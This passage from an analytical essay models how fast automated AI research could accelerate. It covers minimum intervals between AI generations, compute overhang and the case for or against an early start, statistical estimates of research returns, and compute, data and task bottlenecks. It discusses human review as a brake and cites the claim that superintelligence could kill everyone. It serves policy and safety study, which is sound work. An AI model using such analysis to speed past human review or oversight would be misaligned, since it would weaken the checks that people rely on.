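Each round ends with evaluation and human review. Burtsev points out that these can become bottlenecks as research speeds up, even if they caused little delay before. A company could shorten them by letting AI systems do the checking, or by checking less. Little besides the company's own caution keeps human review in place, so people can control how long it takes more easily than they can control the length of an experiment or a training run.

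### Setting a minimum interval on purpose

A company, a law or an international agreement could require a minimum time between one generation of AI researchers and the next. The rule would have an effect only if the minimum were longer than the company would have taken anyway. A three-month minimum would change nothing while training runs take three months, but it would later stop rounds from shrinking to a month or a week.

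A longer interval lowers the average rate during a round only if the gain grows by a smaller factor than the interval does. A modified version of Forethought's simulation gives an idea of how this might turn out. In it, the AI systems doing the research improve only at the end of each round. They keep making discoveries during the round, which all go into the next system. The other inputs are the same as in the previous section's table of peaks at different values of r. The peak is the average rate during the fastest round, and the jump is the largest gain, in years of progress, from one generation to the next.

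| Minimum interval | Peak, r starting at 1.2 | Largest jump, r starting at 1.2 | Peak, r starting at 2 | Largest jump, r starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | very small | about 50 | very small |
| 1 month | 3.9 | 0.3 years | 15 | 1.2 years |
| 3 months | 2.7 | 0.7 years | 7 | 1.8 years |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.0 years | 4.5 | 2.2 years |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 1.3 years | 2.5 | 2.5 years |

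Longer rounds lower the peak most when the explosion would otherwise be most extreme. When r starts at 2, three-month rounds cut the peak from about 50 to 7, and the first five years of progress take about a year instead of four months. The highest peaks in the basic simulation are therefore probably too high if rounds would take a month or more even without a rule requiring it.

Longer intervals between rounds lower the peak rate, but larger jumps offset much of the effect because research continues during each interval. Going from a one-month to a twelve-month interval reduces the peak only sixfold when r starts at 2, and only threefold when it starts at 1.2. The jumps grow by less than the interval because the AI systems run into harder problems during it without getting any better themselves.

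The rule slows the arrival of better systems much more than it slows discovery. In the r = 2 case, discoveries still come at close to 50 years of progress per year for a few days after a powerful new system starts work. They accumulate until the next generation is due, so a company that broke the rule at that point could make most of the jump to the next generation early.

These figures also make the rule look more effective by assuming that the AI researchers don't improve during a round. If the rule lets the company give them better tools, fine-tune them or make them run faster during that time, part of the feedback loop continues at its natural speed. A rule that covered only new training runs or public releases would allow this. To have the effect in the table, the interval would have to apply to every significant upgrade of the systems that do the research inside the company.

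Large jumps are a problem in themselves. Ord worries that they would keep society from learning from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive. With r = 2 and a twelve-month interval, the largest jump is 2.5 years of progress, nearly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Evaluators would have a year to study each system, but what they learned might not apply to the next one.

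A minimum interval between generations would cap the average rate of progress if the size of each jump were also limited. For example, if generations had to be at least three months apart and none could gain more than half a year of progress, the average rate over a round could never exceed 2 years of progress per year. But someone would then have to measure how capable each new system is, whereas enforcing an interval alone requires only reliable dates for when systems start work. Companies don't routinely publish those dates. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training on tasks with checkable answers. Faster growth alone wouldn't show whether rounds are getting shorter, because AI capability can also double sooner when each round brings a bigger gain.

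## Whether starting earlier makes the rise more gradual

A company that reaches full automation with few chips can run few AI researchers and few experiments, so some people have concluded that full automation would be safer if it came early, before anyone had built an enormous stock of chips. They want to avoid a compute overhang, meaning chips that already exist and could suddenly go to AI research once someone makes a discovery or a restriction ends.

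### The case for an early start

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It thinks a slower rise from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, often called the "takeoff", is "easier to make safe". AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought soon and slow was the safest of the four combinations. An early AGI seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang, and it also seemed to make coordination easier.

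Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, start from this passage and try to make the best case for it, though neither fully accepts it. They concede that a slow takeoff in the distant future would be better still, since it would leave more time to prepare, but they argue that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer we wait. When they wrote, there were only a handful of leading AI companies, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. Later there might be more companies, and the supply of compute might jump because of better chip technology, an influx of capital or the end of a moratorium on large training runs.

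The case also assumes that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Hadshar and Lintz suggest that it is, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they have already seen. One reader of their post guessed that a six-month pause now would mean about three fewer months later on. On that guess, the pause is a net loss only if the later months are worth more than twice as much as the earlier ones.

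Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an older point that sounds similar: "Slower takeoff means faster progress." In a slow takeoff, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Christiano expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI and to change the world a great deal. In a written exchange with him, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that this comparison treats the date of superintelligence as fixed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large impact to be further away.

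Christiano was comparing two views of how the technology works. If AI develops gradually, there will be more progress before the most powerful systems arrive. This doesn't mean that people can make the later stages more gradual by speeding up the earlier ones. Gradual progress can also be fast. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) warns that a takeoff could last less than a year even without a sudden jump.

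### What can build up during a delay

Whether a delay makes the later rise faster depends on what happens to three stocks in the meantime.

- **Chips.** The world keeps making more and better ones, including some for other purposes. According to the essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Most went into video games, but companies could easily use the same kind of chip to train language models.
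- **Unused software ideas.** These are the improvements that nobody has yet found or put to use. Ordinary research uses them up, so a delay that stops research leaves more of them for AI researchers to find quickly.
- **Unspent investment.** This is the money that companies could put into AI but haven't yet. A company that suddenly sees a reason to spend it can rent or buy chips that others are using.

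An early start cannot reduce the remaining potential of investment, cheaper computing and better software all at once. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* measures AI capability by adding up the orders of magnitude gained from each of these sources, and the takeoff begins when the sum reaches 36. If investment supplies two more of the 36, the other sources together supply two fewer, so more of their potential remains when the takeoff begins.

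Starting earlier can therefore mean starting with fewer chips, as Altman's argument requires, if a company reaches full automation sooner through better algorithms. But if it gets there sooner by buying more chips, it has more of them when the rise begins, and more software ideas left to find.

### When more spending now would slow the rise

Money is the stock that companies can use up fastest. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, divides the growth of AI spending into two phases. In the first, the ramp-up, companies make training runs larger partly by spending more on each one. The second begins when the largest runs cost as much as the leading company is willing to pay. After that, runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper.

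If AI reaches the critical point in the second phase, when spending is already at its ceiling, nobody can respond by suddenly multiplying spending. In that case, faster spending now could make the rise slower. If AI reaches the critical point during the ramp-up, faster spending mainly brings the date forward. The rise is hardly any slower, because there is still plenty of room to increase spending when it begins.

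The backfire model is even less favourable to starting early. If spending would have reached its ceiling before the critical point anyway, reaching it sooner doesn't change the peak, although it gives people more time to study capable systems. Otherwise, extra spending raises the peak. The two analyses are compatible because they compare early spending with different alternatives. Early spending makes the rise slower than it would be if a restriction held spending down and then suddenly ended, but no slower than it would be if ordinary growth brought spending to the same ceiling before the critical point.

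One reader of the backfire post objected that it treats the stock of unspent investment as fixed. The reader argued that the relevant measure is the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run, and that the stock of chips doubles every couple of years as spending on chip production grows. Ramping up quickly gives that stock less time to grow. This is a fair point in favour of moving early, but it works best for a company that uses existing chips, because ordering new ones expands the chip industry and makes the stock grow faster.

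Gloor also thinks slowing down too late would be a worse mistake than slowing down too early. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, slowing down too early might still turn out fine, while slowing down too late could be impossible to undo.

### A model of how a pause can backfire

The backfire model has the same three stocks, except that its hardware stock measures how much computing a dollar buys. Before the takeoff, companies use up about 4% of what remains of each stock per year. Once AI can do most intellectual work, the basic rate becomes 100 times higher, with adjustments for delays such as the time needed to build a supercomputer.

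The rate at which software ideas run out also depends on how many AI researchers a company can run. The model assumes that spending 100 times as much on a training run produces a system ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data. The company can then use the training chips to run ten times as many copies of that system. The model also assumes that 100 times as many researchers get ten times as much done. Research speed therefore grows with the fourth root of investment, so a company has to invest 10,000 times as much to do research ten times as fast.

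The main experiment triples the rate at which companies use up unspent investment before the takeoff. The maximum speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute per year without the effect of extra AI researchers, and from 24 to 52 with it. Each order of magnitude is roughly a year of progress. Nearly all of the increase comes from having more chips to run AI researchers on when the takeoff begins.

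Despite the post's title, this experiment doesn't simulate a pause. Its author expects a pause in software research to have a similar effect, because companies would then reach the threshold with more investment and weaker software. That is plausible if companies can still buy chips during the pause, but the experiment has little bearing on a pause that stops them from doing so.

The numbers are also only illustrative. The author chose some parameters arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the post and warned that it might be wrong in important ways. In Davidson's much more detailed compute-centric model, faster growth in AI spending also raised the maximum speed, which somewhat supports the direction of the effect. Neither test includes anyone deliberately limiting the rate. Another reader pointed out that technical constraints determine the speed only when nobody is in control, and that a pause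 might help establish control.

The post's practical suggestion is to improve software without making it cheaper to run many copies. For example, developers could build elaborate tools around a model, making it more capable but much more expensive to use. A company might then start with 10 expensive AI researchers in 2029 instead of 10,000 cheaper ones in 2030. The smaller group would do less research at the critical moment. But the company would have a strong incentive to make them cheaper, and the AI researchers could work on that.

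### Whether progress catches up after a pause

A pause leads to faster progress later only under certain conditions. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists two that apply to a cap on training compute. First, the cap must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Second, progress must then be able to catch up with where it would have been without the cap.

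Companies are unlikely to catch up fully, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one. They would also have missed the revenue, investment and AI research tools that better systems would have brought. The post suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, so that the extra compute doesn't all become available at once.

There are few historical examples of catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by unusually rapid growth. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. In the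 comments, readers suggested warships as another case. Data on naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps for the Italian navy, but not for any other great power.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely, and investors and skilled workers leave banned fields. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for whatever it depends on. Car racers buy almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow chip progress too, though companies would keep the chips they already own. The historical record is also a weak guide to a software-driven explosion, because it covers technologies such as race cars, which don't help design their successors.

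### Objections to racing ahead

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, their reply to the overhang argument, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, rejects racing as "suicidal" because nobody is close to knowing how to make AI reliably care about what its developers want.

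They argue that scarce chips would not keep the rise slow. Even if the first very capable AI needed a large share of the world's computing power, it might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter systems to run at much higher speeds. There seems to be plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

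In terms of the three stocks, an early start leaves many software ideas unused, and these can drive a fast rise by themselves. This is a good objection to the claim that a shortage of chips guarantees a slow takeoff. More chips would still let the AI researchers discover the same algorithms sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that training a system can take far more computing power than running it, so the end of a training run frees hardware to run many copies. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips and could run it on about eight. By that guess, the training chips could run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. A company can therefore have a large overhang even if it has used all its chips for training.

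Their last objection is that Altman used the overhang argument as an excuse for rushing ahead, and that the excuse proved hollow when he then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Aigazine describes an OpenAI plan that includes more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure spending. Altman's motives don't settle whether the argument is right, but the purchases matter because they undo the condition that was supposed to make an early start safer. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Such a limit would reduce the overhang more directly than an early start would.

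### The same threshold with ten times the compute

The scaling rule from the growth equation gives an idea of how much more gradual an early start could make the rise. Suppose a company's software reaches the level needed for full automation today. With today's chips, the rise would last 24 months and peak at 6 years of progress per year. If the software instead reaches that level after the company's research compute has grown tenfold, progress is 10^λ times as fast at every later level of software, where λ is the duplication exponent.

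| λ | Peak, starting now | Peak, starting with ten times the compute | Length of the later rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 12 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 6 | 19 | 8 months |
| 0.7 | 6 | 30 | 5 months |
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 2.4 months |

The backfire model's assumption that 100 times as many researchers do ten times the work corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

On Forethought's assumptions, compute takes about two years to grow tenfold. With λ at 0.7, the early rise ends at month 24, and the later one runs from month 24 to month 29. Waiting two years would thus delay the most powerful systems by only five months, and nearly all the progress would happen in those five months.

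So far, the example holds compute fixed once the rise has begun. Suppose instead that chips keep arriving at the recent pace, and that with fixed compute the peak would have come at the midpoint of the rise. The early rise then takes 14 months and peaks at about 11, while the later one takes four months and peaks at about 35. The early start still has the lower peak, but the difference shrinks from a factor of five to a factor of about three. Getting the full factor of five would require stopping the growth of compute when the rise begins.

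The comparison also assumes that the company needs the same software in both cases. That makes sense if everyone is waiting for a particular discovery, or if a ban keeps a company from using software it already has. Otherwise, a company with ten times the compute could probably achieve full automation with weaker software. Each AI researcher would then need more compute to run, which would reduce the initial speed-up, but there would be more software improvements left to find.

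### Chip investment in 2026

Much of the opportunity to start early with few chips has already passed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI already has enough chips to run millions of AI researchers once the systems are good enough. Spending plans on the scale of OpenAI's also suggest that the ramp-up is not over. Gloor's analysis implies that further spending would mainly bring full automation forward, and the backfire model suggests it would also raise the peak.

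Faster progress in software alone would still let companies reach full automation with fewer chips than they will have later. But competition already gives them strong reasons to improve software as fast as they can, so a deliberate push might add little. It would also leave less time to prepare. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's AI agents already produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work.

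An overhang could also arise without a pause. Li (2026), writing for the US Federal Reserve, notes that many major technologies, such as nineteenth-century canals and railways, led to heavy overinvestment and left much capital unused. If demand for AI fell short of investors' expectations, many chips might stand idle or become cheap to rent. A later discovery could then lead developers to switch them to AI research very quickly.

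At 2026 levels of investment, the overhang argument supports limiting compute growth much more than it supports racing to full automation. It is also a reason to design pauses carefully. If a government stopped software research for two years but let companies keep adding compute at the recent pace, the later peak would be about five times as high in the example with λ at 0.7. The AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown to 2040 would have to deal with a much longer build-up of chips.

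## Statistical evidence on whether research returns, compute and data would hold the rate down

Even if nobody restricts AI research, hard problems, scarce chips or missing data might keep the peak rate low. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that growth that feeds on itself usually follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point growth driven by automated AI research would start to slow. Economists have tried to estimate this from records of past research, but their data are limited and some of the most important results contradict each other.

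### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, follows from two growth rates. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, growing research effort must be exactly making up for growing difficulty. The growth equation then gives

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as much work out of each unit of compute every year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07, which is barely enough for an explosion.

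The estimate of r is very sensitive to the yearly gain in efficiency. With the same growth in staff, a 1.5-fold gain would make r about 0.5, and a tenfold gain would make it 2.7. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happens in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned earlier come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared software gains with publication records in three subfields. For language models the estimate is 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. For computer vision it is 1.3, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.1. For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, the interval is 0.4 to 2.7. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Most of these intervals include 1, so we cannot tell from them whether progress would accelerate.

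Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to see how fast an explosion could become. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This calculation depends heavily on λ, which the growth equation normally keeps at or below 1. Steady growth also reveals only the ratio of the two exponents, not their sizes. With the same r and a λ of 0.7, the tenfold acceleration takes 32 months. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out the jump from putting AI researchers to work. If that jump were eightfold, Forethought's median, a further tenfold acceleration would take only two to four months. All these estimates assume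 that r stays constant and that neither chips nor data run short.

The estimates of r could be too high or too low. Compute grew quickly during the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger training runs. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as better tools. They also measure how much compute it takes to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Using publication records to count researchers could bias the estimates in either direction, since research on language models draws on ideas from other fields whose researchers aren't counted.

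In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback loop already is. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, acceleration sustains itself once each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out at about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high but that the gain per point is rising. So the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself when they wrote, but it may become self-sustaining before full automation.

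### Compute for experiments

Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips can each run only a tenth as many experiments of a given size. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are good substitutes. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. (Tadepalli's σ, in the earlier section on growth models, measured substitution between research tasks.)

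Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies when the supply of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it accelerates only if (1−γ)r is above 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, it accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

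The middle case shows how counting experiments can push returns below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, γ is about 0.67, and Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would then be fastest right after full automation. (Forethought's median r of 1.2 already includes deductions for fixed chips, so it doesn't need the same cut.)

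To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from what cloud providers charge to rent chips. They then fitted two versions of the model. The first relates research compute per employee, K/H, to the wage w and the price of compute c:

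ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the relevant quantity is how many such experiments a company can run. This adds the term (1−σ) ln(training compute) to the equation.

The first version gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

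The two versions give different results because they price the same purchases differently. The first uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. This looks like companies replacing an expensive input with a cheap one. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because the largest models grew so fast. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

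Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year, a ratio they inferred from one press report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second version. Because research compute is a third of training compute in these data, the same figure appears on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains its very close fit.

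Some acceleration is possible even if compute and researchers are complements. With fixed chips and unlimited AI labour, research input can grow by at most a factor of s^(−σ/(1−σ)), where s is compute's current share of research spending. The limits below assume that s is two-thirds and λ is 0.7.

| σ | Largest possible increase in research input | Largest possible increase in the pace of software progress |
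|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times | 13 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The size of the peak depends on how far σ lies below 1. A σ of 0.9 would rule out an endless acceleration but still allow a peak 13 times the earlier pace of software progress. Allowing for errors in the data, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is compatible with values up to about 0.7, at which the pace could roughly double. If that estimate is right, a shortage of experiments would almost remove the peak.

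In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, and companies already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones. Chan and colleagues also expect that more research could improve these predictions. But it is unclear how well small experiments would predict what works for systems quite unlike today's.

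A government could tighten this bottleneck by limiting chips, but which chips it should limit depends on σ. If experiments are hard to replace, taking away some of the chips that run them lowers the peak directly. If they are easy to replace, AI researchers can make up for much of the loss, so the limit has to cover the chips that run AI researchers too. A limit on all research chips works in both cases. Limiting only the size of the largest training runs could loosen the bottleneck if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, because a company could then run more experiments close to that size.

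### Improvements that work only at large scale

Training compute may also be a bottleneck. In a February 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that much of what looks like software progress may come from using a few old ideas at ever larger scales.

The main evidence is a set of experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ training calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. If the trend continues to 10²³ calculations, the total efficiency gain from all the improvements they studied would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute past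 efficiency gains largely to many small changes.

This matters for the peak because training runs couldn't keep growing during an explosion on fixed chips. In Ho's interpretation, models of an explosion attribute to researchers gains that came from more compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, suggests that software might improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r and could easily prevent an explosion.

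But many estimates of r also use an old figure for software progress, a threefold gain a year. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Using the new figure roughly doubles r, so the two corrections would about cancel out. Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks overall, but still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across another five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that AI improved a lot in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, an improvement that better data may explain more easily.

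Cunningham and colleagues describe what would happen in an extreme case. Let T be training compute, A the quality of algorithms, and capability

C = T × min(A, T)

Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until training compute increases, however many AI researchers a company has. The paper also suggests that the past may mislead us, because companies expected to have more compute every year and so looked for methods that suit large training runs. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now.

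Dependence on scale could lower the peak or end the rise early, unless researchers changed the direction of their work. Capping training compute would tighten this limit, but as Whitfill and Wu's second version suggests, it might also reduce the compute that useful experiments need, so the cap could raise or lower the peak. A cap that also covers research chips avoids this problem.

### Data

Companies have improved AI partly by finding better training data, and they may run out of people who can supply it. Davidson's 2026 paper distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Davidson doesn't expect quantity to matter much during an explosion, because better software achieves the same capability with less data as well as less compute. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

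Data quality is more of a problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. This brings the data closer to the quality of the best human work. To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes more computing and more careful checking. This is possible in principle, since people can already set problems that are harder to solve than to check.

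The coverage problem comes from AI's own discoveries. Current systems understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. No such material would exist for a design that an automated researcher invented last week. A single write-up wouldn't be enough, because AI systems still need far more examples than people do. An automated researcher might therefore match people on today's methods but fall behind them on the methods it invents. Davidson calls the resources needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax".

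Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. If every step takes 50% longer because good data are harder to make, the second step can still be faster than the first. Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made the whole explosion more than twice as long. Steps that take 50% longer would lower the peak rate by a third, and steps that take twice as long would halve it.

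This argument depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If each generation needed disproportionately more work to create data for the next, the shortage would reduce r itself, and the acceleration could stop. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements. The best evidence for a mild effect is that data in many areas have already come close to the quality of the best human work, apparently without slowing software progress.

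AI research is also unusually well suited to machine-made data, because an AI system can change a program, run it and see whether it works. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares artificial training environments to a video game that an AI can play billions of times. Feedback in biology is much slower and more expensive.

Data could still delay full automation, since there are far fewer records of good research judgement than of good code. That delay might raise the later peak if companies kept buying chips in the meantime. A government would find it hard to make data scarcer on purpose, because AI companies themselves produce much of the data about AI research, so outsiders have little to withhold.

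### Practice in the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed thinks that AI systems improving themselves in a data centre would keep getting better at tests while learning little about most of the world.

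The argument starts from the observation that AI gets good at what it practises. Programmers have left behind an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. Most jobs have left only descriptions of the work, and negotiating with an armed group may have left almost no useful record. An AI system that learns from very few examples still needs some. Reed doesn't think simulations can supply them, partly because nobody can simulate what customers want before they have had a chance to choose. Even in programming, tests can mislead. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

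Davidson agrees that a trained system often does badly outside its training, but argues that its learning method can transfer very well. The same learning method mastered both chess and Go, and engineers developed the transformer for text before it proved useful for images and sound. On this view, an explosion would produce a better learning method, which AI systems could then use to learn ordinary jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

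Reed replies that researchers cannot tell whether a learning method is general without trying it on a varied set of real problems. The disagreement is therefore about whether the tasks available on computers are varied enough. These tasks are already very varied, which favours Davidson, but success on them might not carry over to work that depends on other people's reactions.

If Reed is right, the peak in AI research ability could be just as high, but broader abilities would improve later and more gradually. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, and only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research. The delay in broader abilities would give society more time to adapt to AI in most jobs, but would offer less protection in areas such as hacking, where an AI can practise on a computer.

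Policy could slow the growth of broad abilities by restricting where companies use AI and what data they collect there. Firms could also slow it by refusing to share records of their work. These measures would do little to slow AI research inside the data centre.

### Tasks that resist automation

A small number of tasks can hold up all the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study this in a model where several fields of research help one another. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The model also assumes that economic growth pays for more research, so its results are only indirect evidence about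 an explosion driven by software alone.

Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate how fast automation is advancing. To estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, Tadepalli uses 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. On this breakdown, each doubling of the length that AI can handle automates about 60% of the work left to people. This gives returns to capability of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2. The estimate assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, but research judgement may be difficult for other reasons.

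Until every research task is automated, the remaining tasks limit how far output can rise. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well other work can substitute for those tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise output about sixfold if people still have to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they have to do a tenth. If other work can't substitute for them at all, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

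Policy could create this bottleneck more easily than the others, by reserving some tasks for people. By the same arithmetic, reserving a tenth of tasks would hardly lower the peak if AI could compensate by doing more of the other tasks. But it would lower the peak a great deal if the reserved tasks included one that no amount of other work could replace, such as a person's approval before a new system starts doing research.

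Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI becomes very good at improving one of them. Even if that process becomes a thousand times as efficient, total compute falls only by about half. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall, so the spurt could have a high peak but would add little to total progress.

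Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment, published in July 2026, that fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and at first they found improvements cheaply. Their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human work declined much less. Newer systems may do better.

### Experiments that could settle the disagreements

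AI companies could run most of the useful tests themselves, and several would cost little compared with a large training run.

- **Compute and labour.** Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. AI researchers could stand in for people to make this cheaper. Cheaper still, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost nothing, Whitfill and Wu's second version would look much more likely.
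- **Scale.** Someone could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with much larger training runs, and include better data and later training. A second group could search for improvements with training compute held fixed. If it kept finding large ones, dependence on scale would be a weak limit.
- **Data.** To measure the paradigm tax, a company could remove what people have written about a particular method from the training data, replace it with material written by AI, and test how well the new system uses the method. Repeating this with later generations would show whether the handicap stays constant, as Davidson expects.
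- **Transfer.** Davidson proposes developing a learning method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, including a few from the real world. Reed's argument predicts that the method would do much worse on tasks that depend on how people react.
- **Efficiency.** Tadepalli finds that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies could report how much compute their newest systems need to reach a fixed score. They could also publish how much they spend on running AI researchers, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

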